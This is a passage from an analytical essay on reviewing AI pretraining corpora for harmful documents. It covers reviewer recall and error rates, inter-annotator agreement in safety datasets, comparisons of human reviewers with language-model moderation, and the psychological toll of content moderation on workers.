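Part of this gap comes from disagreement about what counts as relevant, rather than from carelessness. Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon lawyer who co-wrote the study, ruled on the 1,487 documents where the two teams disagreed. The documents he ruled relevant, plus those both teams had marked relevant, came to 955. The original review had found 216 of them, a recall of 23%. This figure is unfair to the original lawyers if they used a narrower definition of relevance.

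Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, treated Oot's rulings as gold labels for the two teams. By that standard, Team A had a recall of 77% and a precision of 61%, and Team B had 84% and 56%. These figures imply false positive rates of about 12% and 16%. If either team made mistakes at the same rates in the example corpus, it would do much worse than the imaginary reviewer:

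| | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary reviewer | 95% | 5% | 20,500 | 20.5 million |
| Team A | 77% | 12% | 94,000 | 48 million |
| Team B | 84% | 16% | 67,000 | 65 million |

The real recall of both teams may have been even lower, because Oot ruled only on documents where the teams disagreed, so a relevant document that both had missed never counted against them. But relevance to a legal request can be vaguer than a well-written safety rule, so reviewers might do better with the safety rule.

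Roitblat and colleagues also had two companies sort the documents with software. The programs found 46% and 53% of the documents that the original lawyers had marked as relevant, about the same as the human teams. The programs marked fewer additional documents, so their precision against the original review was higher, at 27% and 29% compared with 20% and 18% for the teams. One company had used the re-review team's decisions to prepare its system, so the comparison is not fully independent. Roitblat also worked for OrcaTec, a company in the field.

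Grossman and Cormack went further, using results from the 2009 TREC competition. The collection held 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, an energy company. In technology-assisted review, people judge some of the documents and software uses their decisions to find more. Two teams that worked this way did better than the official human assessors could have done by reading the entire collection. The human result is an estimate, because nobody read the whole collection. Their method also relied on people, but those people read far fewer documents.

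Software can fail badly too, especially when people have to guess the right search terms. Roitblat and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and search specialists looked for documents about a train accident. The searchers thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. One side's papers called the accident "the unfortunate incident", and others used words like "problem" or "difficulty". A blocklist for a corpus has the same weakness, since it can't catch a dangerous document that doesn't use the listed terms. The searchers' overestimate is also a reason not to rely on reviewers' own estimates of how much they have caught.

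Scientists do similar screening when they write a systematic review, which gathers all the research on a medical question. Two people usually read the abstract of every paper found in a database search and decide whether to look at the full text. In *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) compared 329,332 of these decisions by 86 reviewers with the final lists of included papers. The error rate was 10.76%, counting both wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions.

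Some of those errors were sensible, such as keeping a doubtful abstract so that someone could read the full paper, which the study counts as a mistake if the paper is later rejected. But the study could not count the errors where both reviewers wrongly rejected a relevant paper, because those papers never reached the final list. The reviewers were trained people reading short texts in their own field, and about 5% of the papers were relevant, a much higher share than the 0.1% assumed for harmful documents.

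### Rare targets and long shifts

A reviewer's recall may also fall when harmful documents are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to checking luggage at an airport. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

People who rarely find anything come to expect nothing, and they stop looking sooner. They also need stronger evidence before they report a target. OrcaTec (2011) argued on theoretical grounds, without measuring it, that lawyers' decisions similarly depend partly on the share of relevant documents in the collection and on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If reviewers do demand stronger evidence, they should also flag fewer harmless documents, so the effect would raise precision a little while lowering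 recall.

In the example corpus, harmful documents would be ten times rarer than the rarest targets in the experiment. A reviewer reading 16 documents an hour would see one about every 62 hours of work, or roughly every two weeks. If reviewers missed 30% of them, about 123,000 harmful documents would stay in the corpus, six times as many as with 95% recall. Reading a page is slower and more deliberate than glancing at a picture, so the drop in recall might be smaller, but we can't assume it would be zero.

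This is also a reason to distrust recall figures from a prepared test. A developer might give applicants a test in which half the documents are harmful, hire those who catch 95% of the harmful ones, and then find that they catch a much smaller share in the real corpus. A realistic test would hide a few known harmful documents in a long run of ordinary ones, without telling reviewers when to expect them.

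The developer could also plant extra harmful documents throughout the review to keep reviewers alert. To make 10% of the documents harmful, it would have to add about 110 to every 1,000. Reviewers would have 11% more to read, or about 1,900 more reviewer-years of work for the example corpus, and would see much more disturbing text. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people still missed 16% of the targets when targets were that common.

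Attention also falls with time. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and report an occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour. Corpus review is more varied than watching a dial, but a shift lasts much longer than half an hour. Breaks would help, but they would leave less time for review. Random checks should cover the end of the shift as well as the beginning, because a steep decline could be missed in a team's average.

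### People compared with language models

Meta has made the largest claims for software that replaces human reviewers. In March, Meta (2026) announced that new AI systems had caught twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Its latest tests show a smaller advantage across all its rules. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a company statement that, on average, the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations.

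These claims also imply an upper limit on the human reviewers' recall. If the systems found 110 violations for every 100 that reviewers found in the same material, the reviewers' recall was at most 100 ÷ 110, or 91%. For sexual solicitation, it was at most 50%. The actual figures would be lower unless the systems caught everything. This reasoning fails if the systems examined more posts than the reviewers did, and Meta has not published enough detail to rule that out.

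Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before using it. The paper doesn't give the number of test posts, their languages or the share that broke the rules. If the experienced reviewers all make the same mistake, a system that copies it will appear correct. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, adds that the models learn from reviewers' past decisions, so they may learn the reviewers' mistakes too.

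Several Meta employees gave the Guardian a less favourable account of the change in November 2026, and one called it "really a mess". They said the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's report that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Users also find it harder to reach someone who can correct a mistake.

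Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). These counts depend on which cases reach the group, and some of the takedowns may have been justified. Like appeals, they can suggest a change but can't measure an error rate.

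Meta's test results and its employees' complaints could both be accurate. A system can make fewer mistakes on average and still do worse on satire, slang or less widely spoken languages, because most posts are easy to judge and most test data may be in widely spoken languages. Meta's figures are mildly encouraging for the software. Its overall precision on Instagram rose from just over 87% to about 92% as language models took over more decisions, and Meta credits the models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook. But several other things changed in the same months, and Meta has also started using AI to help measure prevalence, so later prevalence figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

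In the video comparison by Levi and colleagues, described earlier, people did better than models, with an F1 score of 0.98. But risky videos were common in that test. If the people had 98% recall and 98% precision on an even mix of risky and safe videos, their false positive rate would be 2%, and their precision in the example corpus would be less than 5%.

The same arithmetic applies to software. If a model made 13% fewer false positives than the reviewer with a 5% rate, it would still wrongly remove about 17.8 million documents from the example corpus. Finding 10% more violations would make a bigger difference. If people found 80% of violations and a model found 88%, the number of harmful documents left in the corpus would fall from 82,000 to 49,000.

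A developer can also adjust a model more precisely than a workforce. A lower threshold for removal applies equally to every document, while reviewers asked to be stricter will each interpret that differently. But a single model repeats the same mistake on every document of the same kind, and running it three times won't reveal the problem. People with different knowledge may catch some of what it misses, as long as they don't simply defer to its output.

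## Whether reviewers agree on what is harmful

The error rates above compare reviewers with gold labels, which assumes that every document has a right answer. That is true of some documents. If a reviewer keeps a page of working instructions for a nerve agent because they don't recognise the chemistry, they have made an error, and a chemist could show them why. But competent reviewers can also understand a page equally well and still disagree about whether it is harmful. Extra readers can correct errors, but when the reviewers disagree in this way, they only show how opinion is divided.

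Reviewer error and reasonable disagreement are easy to confuse, because in both cases one reviewer has written "keep" and another "remove". *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) describes two doctoral researchers who labelled harmful text and mostly agreed. Some of their differences were errors that arose because one of them didn't know certain obscure terms. In other cases the harm depended on context, and the two could reasonably differ.

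### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of documents on which two reviewers give the same verdict. Like accuracy, it can be very high simply because harmful documents are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the reviewers would agree if each flagged their usual share of documents at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance.

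Suppose two reviewers each flag 1% of documents, and half of the documents on each reviewer's list are also on the other's. For every 10,000 documents, the counts are:

| | B flags | B keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A keeps | 50 | 9,850 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

They agree on 9,900 documents, so raw agreement is 99%. By chance, both would flag 0.01 × 0.01 of the documents and both would keep 0.99 × 0.99, a total of 98.02%. Kappa is therefore:

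(0.99 − 0.9802) ÷ (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.49

In the example corpus, each reviewer would remove about 4.1 million documents, but only about 2 million would be the same ones.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Here that is 1 − (0.01 ÷ 0.0198), or about 0.49 again. Alpha works with any number of reviewers, even when some labels are missing, and can count two close ratings on a scale as a smaller disagreement than two distant ones. By a common convention, an alpha of 0.8 is enough for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones.

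Kappa, which corrects raw agreement for chance, depends heavily on how common harmful documents are. Two reviewers with 95% recall, a 5% false positive rate and independent errors would agree on 90.5% of documents whatever the mix. Their kappa would be 0.81 if half the documents were harmful, but 0.02 if 1 in 1,000 were. It is so low in the second case because most of the documents they flag are harmless, and they rarely flag the same harmless ones. A kappa from a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to how well the same people would agree on a real corpus. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports both raw agreement and kappa because near-unanimous labels can produce a low kappa.

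### Agreement in published safety data

Most agreement figures are for short text. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) had at least ten crowd workers judge whether each of 115,737 Wikipedia comments contained a personal attack. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) used 1,351 tweets from two widely used hate speech datasets and asked five people per tweet whether it offended them and whether it could offend anyone.

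Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to corpus review in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They showed two linguistics students 500 sentences from Common Crawl and asked, "Would you remove this document?" They deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. The two experts who labelled 491 whole web pages for *Towards Safer Pretraining* each had more than five years' experience of judging such material.

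Recent datasets mostly concern conversations with language models. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) chose prompts that were hard for a classifier to label. *SalamahBench* (2026) covers answers from Arabic language models, and *CyberDualEval* (2026) covers cybersecurity material that could help both attackers and defenders. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators decided whether a system should allow, warn about, review or refuse each item.

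| Items | Reviewers per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 115,737 Wikipedia comments (Wulczyn and colleagues) | 10 or more | α 0.45 |
| 1,351 tweets, "offensive to anyone" (Sap and colleagues) | 5 | 76%, κ 0.48 |
| The same tweets, "offensive to you" | 5 | 74%, κ 0.30 |
| 500 web sentences (Stranisci and colleagues) | 2 | 85%, κ 0.46 |
| 491 web pages (*Towards Safer Pretraining*) | 2 experts | α 0.77 |
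| 225 difficult prompts (Ferrao and colleagues) | 2 or more | κ 0.55 |
| 1,440 model answers in Arabic (*SalamahBench*) | 2 | 86%, κ 0.71 |
| 430 cybersecurity items (*CyberDualEval*) | 3 | 53%, α 0.62 |
| 27,819 action labels (*Guarding with Judgment*) | 2 | 86% |

None of the kappas or alphas reaches 0.8. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the items, the scales and the share of harmful material differ. But the best result for web text came from experienced specialists, and the students' result is a more realistic guide to how much newly hired reviewers would agree.

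People seem to agree more about requests than about answers. In *AURA* (2025), kappa was 0.83 for whether a request was harmful and 0.62 for judgements of the response. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people judged each item, and their verdicts matched the dataset's own labels 88.1% of the time for simple requests but 72.6% for responses. A request usually shows what the person wants. Pretraining documents are more like answers, because a reader has to judge how much the text would help someone do harm.

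Even a very large panel may disagree with safety experts. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. The researchers excluded 19 raters for careless work. The majority verdict of the remaining 104 differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all the conversations, only the expert called the conversation unsafe, and in 4% only the majority did. These experts also wrote rating guidelines, so they may have applied a stricter standard.

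Many datasets come with no figure for how much their annotators agreed. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 annotation tasks in language research and found that papers often don't report agreement, annotator training or how the researchers resolved disputes. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found the same problem in safety data for individual languages. One good reason for the gap, it points out, is that measuring agreement requires showing abusive text to more people.

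### Labels that failed a second look

Answers labelled less harmful in a widely used safety dataset are often still harmful. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset contains conversations in which crowd workers tried to provoke a model and then compared two of its answers. The workers were given no definition of harm. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, reread 4,200 of the answers that workers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable refusals or explanations, 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to give a useful answer, and 43.7% were harmful.

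The workers had to choose the less harmful of two answers, and sometimes both were bad, so preferring a bad answer was not necessarily a mistake. The problem was that developers then treated "less harmful" as "harmless". Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used a language model to recheck two such datasets. It classified 82.2% of the preferred answers in one of them, PKU-SafeRLHF, as unsafe. In the single-turn part of the other, Anthropic's dataset, it classified 87.2% of the rejected answers as safe, since people had often rejected answers for being unhelpful.

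Direct safe-or-harmful labels can also change. When Ferrao and colleagues had people relabel 1,275 prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset, 72% of the new labels matched the old ones. These prompts were difficult, so agreement across the whole dataset is probably higher. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 labels in another dataset, BeaverTails, could change if different people labelled it. This figure is extrapolated from language models, which gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the items.

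### Why reviewers differ

The most obvious cause of disagreement is vague rules. Anthropic did not define harm for its crowd workers, and some tried to get the model to talk about violent crime, while one asked what it would write in alphabet soup. The wording of a question also affects the answers. In the study of tweets, raters were considerably more likely to say that a tweet could offend someone than that it offended them. A corpus reviewer asked whether a page is "offensive" could reasonably interpret the question either way.

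Missing context is a particular problem when raters judge text in a dialect. Sap and colleagues found that labels in two hate speech datasets were linked to African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. A classifier trained on one of them wrongly marked 46% of inoffensive tweets in that dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users. When raters were not told which dialect a tweet was probably in, 42.5% said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. The share was 33.1% among raters who were told, and 30.1% among those who also had to think about the author's likely race.

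Most of these raters were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the pattern is common. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in all five sets of tweets it examined. A corpus reviewer would have even less information than these raters, since documents often come with no details about their authors.

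Raters' beliefs also affect their ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their views. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between raters. Ratings also correlated with conservative politics (−0.44) and with the belief that hate speech is harmful (+0.53).

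The rater's own race mattered less. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. The political pattern reversed for other kinds of text. More conservative participants rated African American English as more toxic, and participants with traditional values objected more to swearing. In a second study with 571 posts and 173 raters, the links between beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts were weaker but in the same direction.

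A developer therefore can't assume that a large team will be neutral. If one contractor hires all the reviewers from one city, their shared views will shape the whole corpus, and comparing their judgments with each other won't reveal this.

Some cases are hard to judge even with clear rules and plenty of context. The three annotators for *CyberDualEval* chose the same level of risk only 52.5% of the time, but were within one level of each other 86.8% of the time. Ferrao and colleagues also found that people usually chose neighbouring points on a four-point scale. These reviewers had similar views of the material, but if a filter's threshold falls between two neighbouring ratings, that small difference decides whether a text is kept or removed.

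### Three difficult documents

Even two virologists who notice the same dangerous step in a paper on how to grow a virus in the laboratory could disagree about its risk. They might differ on how much the step adds to what is already public, or how hard the remaining steps would be.

Shared rules may not be enough to make experts agree. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), a second radiologist labeled a set of possible answers using the same safety rules as the first. They agreed on 79.4% of the labels for whether an answer was unsafe, but on only 59.8% for whether it was high-risk.

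Reviewers might agree more often if they were asked more specific questions. For *BioDisclose* (2026), two annotators judged language models' biomedical answers using definitions of five critical details for each scenario, then chose one of four levels of disclosure. Reviewers of the virology paper could similarly check it for specific details on a list instead of deciding whether it "seems dangerous". Someone with the right expertise would have to write that list, keep it secure, and update it when a new technique became a concern.

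A rule against slurs removes a novel with a racist narrator, while a rule against promoting hatred probably keeps it, since the author may have written the narrator to condemn him. A reviewer who sees only one chapter can't tell whether that was the intention. Reading the whole book would help, but two people could still disagree about whether its literary value outweighs pages of convincing abuse, especially if one of them belongs to the group the narrator despises. The author's intention may also matter less when training a model, which learns to predict the narrator's sentences either way.

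Automated filters do not help settle what is harmful. Stranisci and colleagues found that two student annotators wanted to keep 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence from a review about two characters, one of them a drag queen. But the students' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was only 0.46 (kappa), so their own standard was not very stable.

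A news report that quotes extremist propaganda is easier to judge, because a clear rule can settle most cases. *Towards Safer Pretraining* classes neutral reporting as topical, so reviewers correctly following its rules would keep the page. The Wikipedia project's instructions listed an attack "being reported or quoted" as a form of attack, so reviewers correctly following them would flag the same page.

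Software can still misapply a rule that people have agreed on. Most of the false positives from the classifier in *Towards Safer Pretraining* were pages that only reported hateful or violent incidents. Other cases are borderline, such as a news site that reprints an entire manifesto under a two-sentence introduction. The developer would have to decide how much quotation to allow.

### One standard or a range of views

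Researchers disagree about what to do with conflicting labels. One approach is to treat them as a sign of unfinished work, so the developer writes more precise instructions, trains reviewers on examples, and has a senior person decide the cases that remain. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* reports that agreement between reviewers (kappa) rose from 0.435 to 0.552 over successive rounds of labelling in a project on political hate speech in Swahili. It also reports that agreement was highest when people from a language community had designed the categories for that community.

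The strongest evidence for precise rules comes from a test of a language model. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the model separate criteria for each prompt, listing specific harms and exceptions such as objective discussion. Its verdicts matched human labels for 95.3% of 236 responses, compared with 87.3% when it had only a general instruction. Giving it a detailed definition of the relevant category instead didn't help (86.9%).

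That would be hard to copy in a corpus review. The average set of criteria was 4,060 characters, or roughly 680 English words. Reading that much for every document would add nearly three minutes to the 3.84 minutes needed to read the document itself. Reviewers could do this for a few disputed documents, but they would have to rely on general rules for most.

The other approach is to keep some disagreement as information. Aroyo and colleagues argue that safety has no single correct label, since people's social experience affects what they consider safe. Sap and colleagues recommend recording who gave which ratings rather than relying only on a combined verdict. On this view, a majority vote can discard the judgement of the people who understand a text best, such as speakers of a dialect who know that a phrase is friendly.

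Suppose that a fifth of reviewers recognise a passage as demeaning to their group and want to remove it, while everyone else wants to keep it. If the developer picks three reviewers at random, the chance that at least two are from the fifth is:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

With eleven reviewers, the chance that at least six want to remove the passage falls to about 1%. Adding reviewers to a majority vote reduces independent errors, but it also makes a minority view less likely to affect the result.

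Keeping the full range of labels can also improve classifiers. Wulczyn and colleagues trained classifiers on either the majority verdict on each comment or the share of people who called it an attack. Training on the shares gave better results, even at predicting the majority verdict, because the classifier could learn the difference between a comment that six people out of ten consider an attack and one that all ten do.

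But not every minority view deserves to be preserved. A developer that keeps every label also keeps those from people who rate racist posts as harmless because they hold racist beliefs themselves. Some unusual labels are careless, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that sincere differences are hard to separate from noise. The developer therefore still needs someone to decide whose judgement counts on which subject.

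A filter has to keep or drop each document. If reviewers all apply one written standard, the decision should not depend on who reads the document, and outsiders can criticise the rule. The developer has to choose what share of votes is enough for removal if reviewers apply a range of views instead. For example, if three of ten reviewers would remove a novel, a majority rule keeps it but a 20% threshold removes it. If only one of the ten reads it, chosen at random, it has a 30% chance of removal.

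The threshold for removal can differ by type of content. For weapons knowledge, where missed documents can do serious harm, a developer could remove a document if even one qualified reviewer objects. For hateful text, where removing too much can make a model harder to control, it could require broad agreement. It could also keep disputed passages and mark them as unsafe, as *Safety Pretraining* did. For technical material, having specialists settle disagreements makes more sense than polling the general public, because many of the disputed questions have factual answers. The case for keeping a range of reviewers' views is strongest for toxicity.

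Either approach would be expensive to apply to every document. Ten readings of the whole example corpus would cost about $3.3 billion at the Sama price. A developer could afford ten readings per document only for a small sample, which it could use to write rules or train a classifier.

### Why agreement doesn't prove accuracy

High agreement shows that reviewers are applying the same standard, but that standard can still be wrong. Two people who flag every page containing the word "virus" would agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and remove a large amount of harmless medical text. Raters who don't know a dialect may also agree that a friendly tweet is offensive.

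Training can produce agreement in the same way. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) had three experts label 50 samples and discuss the ambiguous ones until they reached consensus. The experts later had a kappa of 0.74 on items where their first votes had conflicted. The discussion gave them a shared interpretation, but someone outside the group might have chosen a different one. *Guarding with Judgment* took the useful precaution of sending 932 labels to adjudication, even though both annotators had agreed on them, because a language model had labelled those items differently.

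Disputed labels also limit what a developer can prove about a classifier. If two annotators agree 85.5% of the time, a classifier that copies one of them perfectly will score 85.5% against the other. Two classifiers that score 86% and 88% might then differ only in which annotator's labels they match more closely.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a review of 1,420 cases in which a safety classifier had apparently failed public tests. The classifier's developers concluded that the test label was wrong in 51.5% of the cases, the classifier was wrong in 45.6%, and the rest were controversial. The developers had an interest in blaming the labels. They also checked only the apparent failures, so they would not have found cases where the label and the classifier were both wrong.

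Replacing people with software doesn't remove the disagreement. Stranisci and colleagues compared three models that check text for safety, each of which had learned its developer's view of what counts as harmful. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but only 0.34 and 0.30 with the third model, Llama Guard. Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy and give more weight to privacy and intellectual property.

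Wulczyn and colleagues evaluated a classifier without assuming that any one label was correct. They used one group of workers to predict another group's verdict, then compared the classifier's predictions with the first group's. The classifier did as well as three workers combined. Software can therefore replace a small panel, though it may also copy the panel's prejudices.

The limit is most severe when harmful documents are rare. Suppose a developer tests a perfect filter on 100,000 random documents, of which 100 are harmful. The people who label the test set find all 100 but also mark 1% of the harmless documents as harmful, adding 999 wrong labels. The filter correctly flags the 100, yet its measured recall is:

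100 ÷ (100 + 999) ≈ 9%

The developer could fix much of this by having specialists recheck the 1,099 documents labelled harmful, which is far less work than relabelling the whole set. But specialists may also disagree about borderline documents, and the filter's true recall will then depend on whose judgment the developer accepts.

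## What the work does to reviewers

Most of the evidence on whether reviewing harms people comes from content moderators, who see far more images and video than a corpus reviewer would. Many of them are distressed, but it is less clear what causes the distress, or how much exposure a person can tolerate.

### The outcomes and how researchers measure them

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) can follow a traumatic event. People with PTSD have unwanted memories of the event, avoid reminders of it and stay on guard for danger. *I've Seen Enough* explains that DSM-5, American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, accepts material on a screen as a cause only if the person sees it for work, so a paid moderator can meet the definition.

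Secondary traumatic stress has similar symptoms, but it comes from contact with other people's suffering. Vicarious trauma also changes how people see themselves and the world. *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, the first of two surveys by the psychologist Ruth Spence and colleagues, measured both with a single questionnaire.

Researchers also look for depression and emotional numbing, in which people stop reacting to what they see. *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (2023) reports on interviews with 11 moderators whose work included child sexual abuse material. Everyday situations that resembled the material brought on intrusive thoughts, and some moderators avoided children. The moderators also described cynicism and detachment. Numbing could also make a corpus reviewer less accurate if hateful or violent text starts to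 seem ordinary.

Most studies use questionnaires, which ask people to rate their own symptoms:

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-10 | General distress in the past week, from 0 to 40 | 13 or more is associated with clinical depression |
| PHQ-9 | Depression in the past two weeks, from 0 to 27 | 10 or more means probable major depression |
| PDS-5 | PTSD symptoms in the past two weeks | 27.5 or more means probable PTSD |
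| ProQOL | Secondary traumatic stress in the past 30 days, from 10 to 50 | 22 or less is low, more than 41 is high |

A diagnosis requires a trained interviewer to ask about each symptom and rule out other explanations, so a score above a cut-off is not enough to make one.

### What the surveys found

The main surveys recruited moderators in different ways, but all found a lot of distress. The second survey by Spence's group is Spence and DeMarco (2025), *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*.

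| Survey | Moderators | Recruitment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey by Spence's group | 188 | Professional networks, social media and word of mouth | 34.6% had moderate to severe distress, and 47.6% scored 13 or more on the CORE-10 |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 | One company, where 80% of moderators took part | 24.4% had moderate to severe distress, and 33.8% scored 13 or more on the CORE-10 |
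| *I've Seen Enough*, international | 166 | Emails to contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines | 25.9% had probable PTSD, and 48.5% had probable depression |
| *I've Seen Enough*, United States | 19 | Emails, social media and flyers | 26.3% had probable PTSD, and 42.1% had probable depression |

People whose work has hurt them may be more willing to answer a survey about it. That could have inflated the figures in the first survey, which was open to anyone who saw the link. The second survey largely avoided this problem because most of the company's moderators took part. Its rates were lower, but the average CORE-10 score was still 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a survey of the general population. Neither survey reached people who had already quit.

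The American part of *I've Seen Enough* is small, but it is the most informative because it included interviews and a comparison group. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. Eight scored above the cut-off for depression, and interviewers diagnosed a current mood disorder in three. If the same gap exists elsewhere, the questionnaires greatly overstate how many moderators have a diagnosable illness.

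The comparison group was 26 data labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to see disturbing material. On the questionnaires, 15.4% of them had probable PTSD and 30.8% had probable depression, rates not significantly different from the moderators'. In the interviews, however, 58% of the moderators were found to have had major depression in the past, compared with 27% of the comparison group. The researchers describe moderators as eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this is based on three cases among the moderators and none in the comparison group.

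Technical support can also be stressful, so the comparison may understate the harm from moderation. But the researchers did not assess anyone before they started the job, so some moderators may already have been depressed. At a three-month follow-up, the two groups no longer differed in depression. Interviewers still rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as worse, though mostly below the level of an illness.

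Longer studies are rare. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) notes that researchers have to rely on evidence about emergency dispatchers, journalists and social workers. The longest study of moderators is *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, by Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025). They surveyed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, during their first three months in the job and again at five to ten months, and surveyed 131 of them a third time at 11 to 16 months.

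Average secondary traumatic stress hardly changed, from 21.1 to 21.5 and then 21.2, all in the low range. Burnout, resilience and satisfaction from helping others got slightly worse. This is the most reassuring result so far, but the study has several weaknesses. It had no comparison group, and the researchers all worked for TaskUs, which screens applicants and gave these moderators regular training in coping with stress.

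The 180 people who didn't take a third survey may also have differed from the 131 who did. Based on the published averages, their mean secondary traumatic stress score at the start was about 21.8, compared with 20.2 for the other group. Some had joined too late to take the third survey, but if distressed moderators left, the average for the rest would look stable even as individuals got worse.

Employers control much of the evidence. Spence and DeMarco could not publish their data because the company objected, and they point out that much research on moderators stays inside the companies that do it. Companies may fear bad publicity or lawsuits. Confidentiality agreements may also keep former moderators from speaking. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* examined court records that include such agreements.

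### The diagnoses in Kenya

The most severe findings come from a lawsuit by former Facebook moderators in Nairobi. In December 2024, their lawyers filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, who had diagnosed more than 140 of them with PTSD and other conditions, according to Stockwell (2024), *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*. *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content* puts the share with severe PTSD symptoms at 81%.

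The moderators had seen murders, suicides and child abuse every day. In an affidavit quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, Kanyanya stated that many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped. This suggests that the harm can last. The three-month follow-up in the American study was too short to test this.

These are a psychiatrist's diagnoses, so in one respect they are better evidence than a questionnaire. But everyone he examined was suing, and claimants are more likely to be ill than other moderators and have a financial reason to report symptoms. About three quarters of the 185 claimants in the case had a diagnosis, but that is weak evidence of the rate among all moderators.

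Evidence from outside the lawsuit makes the diagnoses more credible. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former university science teacher who began to see his friends' faces in the shadows after a few weeks of moderating for Sama. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) reports a case of PTSD in a moderator treated in Barcelona. Individual cases show that serious illness can follow the work, but not how often it does.

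### Content and working conditions

Moderators also face quotas, surveillance, low pay and short contracts, any of which could make a person ill. It matters to a developer whether these conditions or the disturbing text cause the illness, because it could offer its reviewers better conditions but could not remove the text from the job.

In the first survey by Spence's group, moderators who saw distressing content every day had more distress and secondary trauma than those who saw it less than once a month. The link with exposure was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for whether moderators talked to colleagues about difficult material, heard how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks.

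The researchers conclude that a supportive workplace protects people. That is plausible, but distress can also make people withdraw from colleagues or feel guilty about resting. Lack of support would then be partly a symptom of distress, and controlling for it would hide some of the content's effect.

*I've Seen Enough* also found that moderators who rated their workplace culture as poor were more depressed, but it found no clear link between workplace culture and PTSD. Most of the international moderators earned $30,000 a year or less, and most of the Americans earned at least $90,000, yet about 26% of each group had probable PTSD. Pay therefore seems to explain less than one might expect, but the American group is too small, and the cost of living too different, to rule out an effect.

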